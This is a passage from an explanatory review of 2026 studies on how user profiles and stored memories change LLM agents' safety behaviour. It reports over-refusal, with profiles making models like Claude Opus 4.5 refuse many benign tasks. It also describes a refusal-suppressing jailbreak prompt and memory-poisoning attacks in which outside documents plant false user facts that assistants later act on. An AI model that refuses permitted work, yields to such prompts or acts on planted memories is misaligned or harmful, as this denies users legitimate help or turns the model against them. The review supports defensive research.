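*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) found the opposite effect. The study used 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a test in which models use tools such as web search to complete multi-step jobs. Each model attempted harmful and benign versions of the tasks with no profile, with a short profile giving an ordinary job and hobbies, and with the same profile plus a sentence disclosing a mental health condition. A judge model scored how much of each task the model completed.

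| Model and tasks | No profile | Short profile | Profile with disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, harmful | 38.9% | 32.1% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harmful | 51.8% | 46.9% | 45.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, harmful | 13.7% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, benign | 59.5% | 50.7% | 44.6% |
| GPT-5.2, benign | 62.3% | 55.7% | 51.9% |

The profiles seem to have made some models more reluctant in general, rather than better at recognising harm. With the full profile, Opus 4.5's score fell by about a fifth on harmful tasks (from 5.5% to 4.4%) and by a quarter on benign ones. It refused 46.0% of the benign tasks, up from 27.8%. Yildirim notes that the additional effect of the disclosure was usually modest and not always statistically reliable.

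A simple prompt designed to suppress refusals undid much of the benefit. It raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on harmful tasks to 85.3% without a profile, and the score stayed above 83% with either profile. Under the same attack, the profiles raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 22.8% to about 28%.

Both studies tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which became less safe with Guo and colleagues' memories but more cautious with Yildirim's profiles, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. A more likely reason is that the memory systems retrieved notes relevant to each request, which could supply an innocent explanation for it, while Yildirim's profiles were the same for every task. The studies also used different kinds of tasks, with one scoring written answers and the other scoring work done with tools.

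*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) provides further evidence that the content of personal text matters. It measured how often 14 models agreed with a user when they should have disagreed. Placing a matching profile just before the question raised this rate in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. A long technical conversation lowered the rate by 1.45 points. The profile's effect weakened in long conversations, and the profiles were artificial, so the rates in everyday use could differ.

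### False memories

An attacker can also alter stored notes. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) showed that outside content, such as a document the assistant reads, can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store an invented fact about the user. The assistant may then act on it in a later conversation, even though the document is no longer present. Defences based on added instructions worked inconsistently.

Genuine memories already in an agent's store offer some protection against false ones. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), correct and relevant existing memories cut the success rate for planting false ones in GPT-4o mini to 25%. But *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that attacks planted false memories more than 95% of the time in four memory systems that already held ordinary conversations, and less than half the time in a fifth, Mem0. In every system, the existing conversations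 weakened the later effects of the false memories because more memories were competing for retrieval.

Planting a false memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will act on it. In one experiment in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, an agent stored about 99% of the false memories but almost never acted on them when it retrieved three memories at a time. Attacks succeeded more often when it retrieved ten. Retrieving more of a user's history may help an assistant personalise its answers, but it also gives a planted memory more chances to influence them.
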